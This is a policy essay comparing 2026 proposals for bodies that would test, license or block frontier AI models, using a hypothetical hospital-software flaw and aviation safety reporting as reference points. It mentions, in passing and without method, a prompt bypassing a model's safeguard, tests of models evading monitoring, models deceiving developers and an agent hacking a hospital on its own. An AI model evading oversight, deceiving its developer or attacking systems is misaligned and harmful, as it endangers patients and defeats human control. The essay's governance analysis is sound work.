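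The ten Dumfries House Principles include the views that prudence at the frontier is common sense, that AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, and that people should remain responsible for the decisions with the gravest consequences. The foundation does not intend them as a system of regulation, according to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026). Unlike the Seoul commitments, they set no deadlines that outsiders could use to count how many companies have complied.

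The King cannot license a model or fine its maker, so executives could speak to him and to each other at little risk. He said he had heard that the talks included robust debate, some disagreement and a readiness to listen. The talks were confidential, so outsiders cannot tell what the companies disagreed about or whether anyone gave way. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, praised the initiative for looking beyond regulation to questions about values, according to Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). A skeptical official could take his praise as a sign that the companies preferred these talks to discussing regulation with the EU.

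The companies do ask something of governments in one passage, where they write that absolute limits on biological weapons, self-copying models and attacks on critical systems will require an international agreement. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who leads an international association for safe AI, welcomed the principles but told the BBC that companies could not go on deciding alone what happens. The companies concede this for the most dangerous uses, but do not say who would check compliance with the limits.

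## Proposals for bodies that could test or block AI models

Anthropic and the government had no agreed procedure for dealing with the bypass of Claude Fable 5's safeguard in June 2026. That year, AI executives, governments and members of Congress proposed bodies that could handle such a case in a more orderly way. The proposals differ most in how much decision-making power the body would have. The difference would show if, for example, someone discovered a week after a model's release that a simple prompt makes it write working attacks on hospital software.

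The table runs roughly from the least power to the most.

| Proposal | Who would run it | Strongest power |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agreed limits (November) | Nobody, since each developer would apply the limits itself | None |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Not yet defined |
| Sam Altman's international forum (July) | Governments and experts, led by the United States | Offering or withholding access to AI |
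| International body suggested by 21 countries and the European Commission (September) | UN member states | Verifying compliance |
| Demis Hassabis's standards body (July) | A board with independent experts, under federal oversight | Keeping a model off the US market |
| Anthropic's framework (June) | A federal agency | Restricting a model already in use |
| Three proposals in Congress | A regulator in the Commerce Department | Blocking dangerous models |

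### Limits that developers would apply themselves

On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. For the first limit, the main question would be whether people can still monitor what the model does, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI said it had paused work on its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether its rivals followed similar standards.

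OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and it published its own figures. Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures too and offered to work on shared measures, but he thought perplexity would make a poor limit by itself. It reflects only the first stage of training, and developers can make a model much more capable in the second stage without changing its perplexity.

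IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) reports Kaplan's example, which compares two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 scored 0.876 on the closely related measure of pretraining loss, where lower is better, and o3 scored 0.902. But o3 scored higher on an index of what models can do, with 149 to GPT-4.5's 137. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan would add tests of finished models, including tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and would place outside auditors inside the companies.

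The two companies gave something up by publishing commercially sensitive figures, so publishing them is a better signal than signing the White House Accord. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that OpenAI calculated its figures with its own code and that outsiders cannot verify them. The proposal also does not address the hospital flaw, because it concerns whether a developer may move on to a more capable model. OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce the proposal and what role governments would have.

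Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a private body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with the other two on an industry self-regulator, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight.

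The companies do not appear to have announced a launch by early December. The claim that government would have no oversight comes from people familiar with the plans, not from the companies, but the plan Hassabis published in July included federal oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, explains that this version stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration.

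The Standards Authority would write rules for prerelease tests and incident reports, and would certify outside auditors. The founders have also discussed whether it should test models itself, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). A developer that found the hospital flaw would presumably report it, and the other members could then check their own models for it. Nobody has explained what would happen to a member that did not report the flaw or refused to fix it.

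### Conditions for access and release

Altman's July proposal gives governments a much larger role. He wrote in the *Financial Times* that a US-led international forum should set standards, analyze risks impartially and make AI available to the countries and companies that follow its rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). One of his models was the International Atomic Energy Agency, which began work on civilian nuclear energy while the United States and the Soviet Union were building up their arsenals.

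Access would matter a lot to a country that had just lost Anthropic's models, but it gives the forum little leverage over a developer, which does not need permission to use its own model. The forum's experts could warn foreign hospitals about the flaw, and those hospitals might believe them more readily than they would the company. Altman also hoped that the forum could govern the developers themselves, though it is unclear how. SiliconANGLE notes that inspectors can examine an aircraft or an enrichment plant, while companies train models in data centers that outsiders can hardly inspect.

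In September, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing before release and for outside experts to have enough access to judge the risks. They also wanted governments to share reports of serious incidents, and asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI passes agreed thresholds. But the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The signatories could warn one another about the hospital flaw and restrict the model where their own laws allowed it, but they could not make an American developer repair the model for everyone.

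Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, had proposed something closer to a licensing system on July 14, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The new body would use benchmark tests to decide which models count as frontier models. Developers would at first submit these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the assessment had proved reliable, a model would have to pass it before its release in the United States.

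The industry would pay most of the costs, while independent experts and open-source developers would have seats on the board. Hassabis wants the body to develop its first tests with the companies and write secret ones later, because a developer can train a model to do well on tests it has seen. He would also let the body coordinate a slowdown if the danger were serious enough. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year.

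Hassabis writes only that developers would work with the body to address critical flaws found after release. This could work well in the hospital case if the company cooperated, since the body's staff would already know the model from testing it. He describes no power to withdraw the model if the company refused. TechCentral points out that his plan leaves export controls in place, so officials could still use those. FINRA can fine and expel brokers, but only because federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join it. An AI version would need a similar law to have the same authority.

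### Powers to block a model

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei argues that government officials should be able to block or reverse the release of a frontier model. He compares these models to aircraft, whose makers must satisfy the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). OpenAI had published a plan eight days earlier that also included an evaluator, but that evaluator could not block anything, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026).

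Anthropic (2026) gave the details in a framework published with Amodei's essay. Developers would test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Independent evaluators would review the results with access to each developer's unredacted reports. The agency could seek fines or stop a developer from releasing more models until it corrected a violation. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict a model already in use.

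The framework also lists possible limits on the agency. The agency might have to sue for these remedies instead of imposing them, and it might be able to act only on listed violations, not on its own view of the risk. It would also have to treat equally capable models alike. Anthropic has an interest in that last rule, since the Pentagon had blacklisted it in March, but other developers would benefit too.

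These limits could make the agency slow to deal with the hospital flaw. Developers would have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". The definition covers stealing or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), actual harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that injures someone, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer. A dangerous flaw that nobody has exploited does not clearly fit any of these, and might first appear in the risk report the developer publishes every six months. The agency might then have to wait for the developer or an evaluator to find a significant risk of catastrophe before it could go to court. The framework allows temporary measures when a catastrophe is imminent, but officials responsible for hospitals would probably still want developers to be required to report serious flaws as well as harm.

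Amodei's later ideas might close part of this gap. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for legislation, which Common Dreams summarizes in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). One is to place independent evaluators with "employee-like access" inside each company, where they could hear about the hospital flaw on the day it surfaced. Another is a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to build its successor. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders think slowing down is not enough and have proposed banning AI that people cannot control.

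Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three other major proposals from members of Congress, none of them yet law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so developers could be unsure what would get a model blocked. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. If an approved model proved flawed, officials would already have a file on it and would have to explain why they had approved it.

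The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside the companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That liability would apply more clearly to an agent that hacked a hospital on its own than to a model that helped a criminal do so. Most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

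The power to block releases would not help much if the developer had already published the model's weights, because users would have their own copies and a repaired version would not replace them. In that case, only testing before release could protect the hospitals.

### Who writes the standards and who enforces them

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, thinks governments should accept the companies' offer of common standards but make the standards enforceable. In Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), he writes that voluntary compliance produces "only a suggestion, not a standard". He points to the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, and to the Basel Committee, which sets capital requirements for banks. Countries that ignore the task force risk being blacklisted,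 which hurts them in financial markets, and national regulators enforce the committee's rules.

Wheeler's examples support his point about consequences, but they do not show that the standards body itself needs the power to punish. The task force and the Basel Committee cannot fine banks, but they write standards that governments and banks act on. A consultative AI body could have influence in the same way if regulators, insurers or large customers refused models that did not meet its standards. The EU's experience with terrorist content also supports Wheeler, since platforms responded better to voluntary requests once officials could issue orders.

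Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejects industry-wide coordination altogether. He argues that each company should take responsibility for the safety of its own products, according to ETV Bharat. He has a point about the hospital flaw, because the developer understands the model best and can repair it fastest. But a slow repair would harm the hospitals rather than the developer, so the developer may not hurry enough. Meta did sign the White House Accord, but its audits stay inside each company, so it fits his view fairly well. If Meta stayed out of the Standards Authority, the members would bear the cost of extra tests while a large competitor did not.

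Other critics worry about who would belong to such a body. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Their standards could require tests that only rich companies can afford. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which would protect most startups, but a company would face the full cost of testing just as it began to compete with the leaders. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself and observes that Anthropic is winning the race that its chief executive wants to slow. A private authority would also lack the government involvement that might reduce its antitrust risk.

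A government agency can also be captured by the industry it regulates. The FAA, which Amodei uses as his model, let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA grounded the plane only after the second crash, when many other countries had already done so. An AI agency would probably depend on developers' expertise similarly, at least at first. It could also serve the president's interests instead of the industry's. TechCentral raises this concern about Hassabis's plan because nothing in it clearly prevents the administration from using the body against companies it dislikes.

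Governments without a frontier developer have reason to distrust either outcome. In August, Aerdts (2026), a Dutch state secretary, confirmed to parliament that European users had lost access to Fable 5 through a purely American decision, with no European say or right of appeal. Hassabis's board would give foreign governments no seat. The South African outlet TechCentral points out that no African government would have a say in which models reach its market. Altman would let other countries take part, but under American leadership. The September statement comes closest to addressing the complaint, because its signatories want countries in every region to have access to evaluators they trust. Those countries would still depend on developers or the American government for access to the model itself.

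### Separating discussion from enforcement

Supporters of a neutral body think companies will share more with people who cannot punish them, as Crawford and Sobel's model would suggest. A government could therefore create two bodies, one to receive confidential reports and one to make decisions.

American aviation has worked this way for half a century. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had almost made the same mistake. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines. The FAA set up a reporting program in 1975 and promised leniency, but pilots did not want to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses. The FAA then asked NASA to collect the reports instead, and the Aviation Safety Reporting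 System opened in 1976. By the late 2010s it was receiving roughly 100,000 reports a year.

NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details from the reports, then alert the FAA and airlines to hazards. Unlike NASA, the FAA can fine pilots and change rules, but it does not use the reports to punish people. It generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes, and the FAA may act on evidence it finds elsewhere.

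This is fairly good evidence for separating the two functions. The FAA had already promised leniency when it collected the reports itself, so the move to NASA probably explains much of the increase in pilots' trust. But pilots would have had little reason to report to NASA if the FAA could have used their reports against them. An AI forum would need similar promises from every department that could punish a developer, and federal officials cannot make them on behalf of state attorneys general or private plaintiffs.

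Anonymity would also be harder to protect. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands of others, but there are so few frontier developers that anyone reading about a flaw in a model released last week could guess whose it was. A developer that reported the hospital flaw might also threaten its own main product, whereas a pilot who reports a confusing chart seldom threatens the airline's. An AI forum could take reports from individual engineers as well as from companies. This would make it more like the aviation system and might reach people who know about accidents before their chief executives do.

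Candid reports also achieve little if nobody acts on them. In November 2018, between the two 737 MAX crashes, an American captain used NASA's system to complain that the plane's flight manual was "almost criminally insufficient", but the plane kept flying for another four months.

The hardest problem for two separate AI bodies would be a developer that reported the hospital flaw in confidence and then did not fix it. The hospitals would remain exposed if the forum's staff had to keep quiet, but developers would be as guarded as before if staff could tell the regulator whenever they liked. The forum could limit both problems by keeping a report confidential for a set period before telling the regulator. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it, though that would be far too long for a flaw that anyone could exploit with a simple prompt.

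The main proposals of 2026 do not separate the functions in this way. Under Hassabis's proposal, the same body would help a company repair a flaw and decide whether its next model may go on sale. Under Anthropic's framework, incident reports would go to the agency that can seek penalties. Two other bodies could receive confidential reports, but neither would be as independent as NASA, which did not run an airline or license pilots. The Standards Authority could receive them if Congress gave the power to block models to someone else, but it would belong to three competitors. The federal center that tests models is part of the department that put Fable 5 under export controls.
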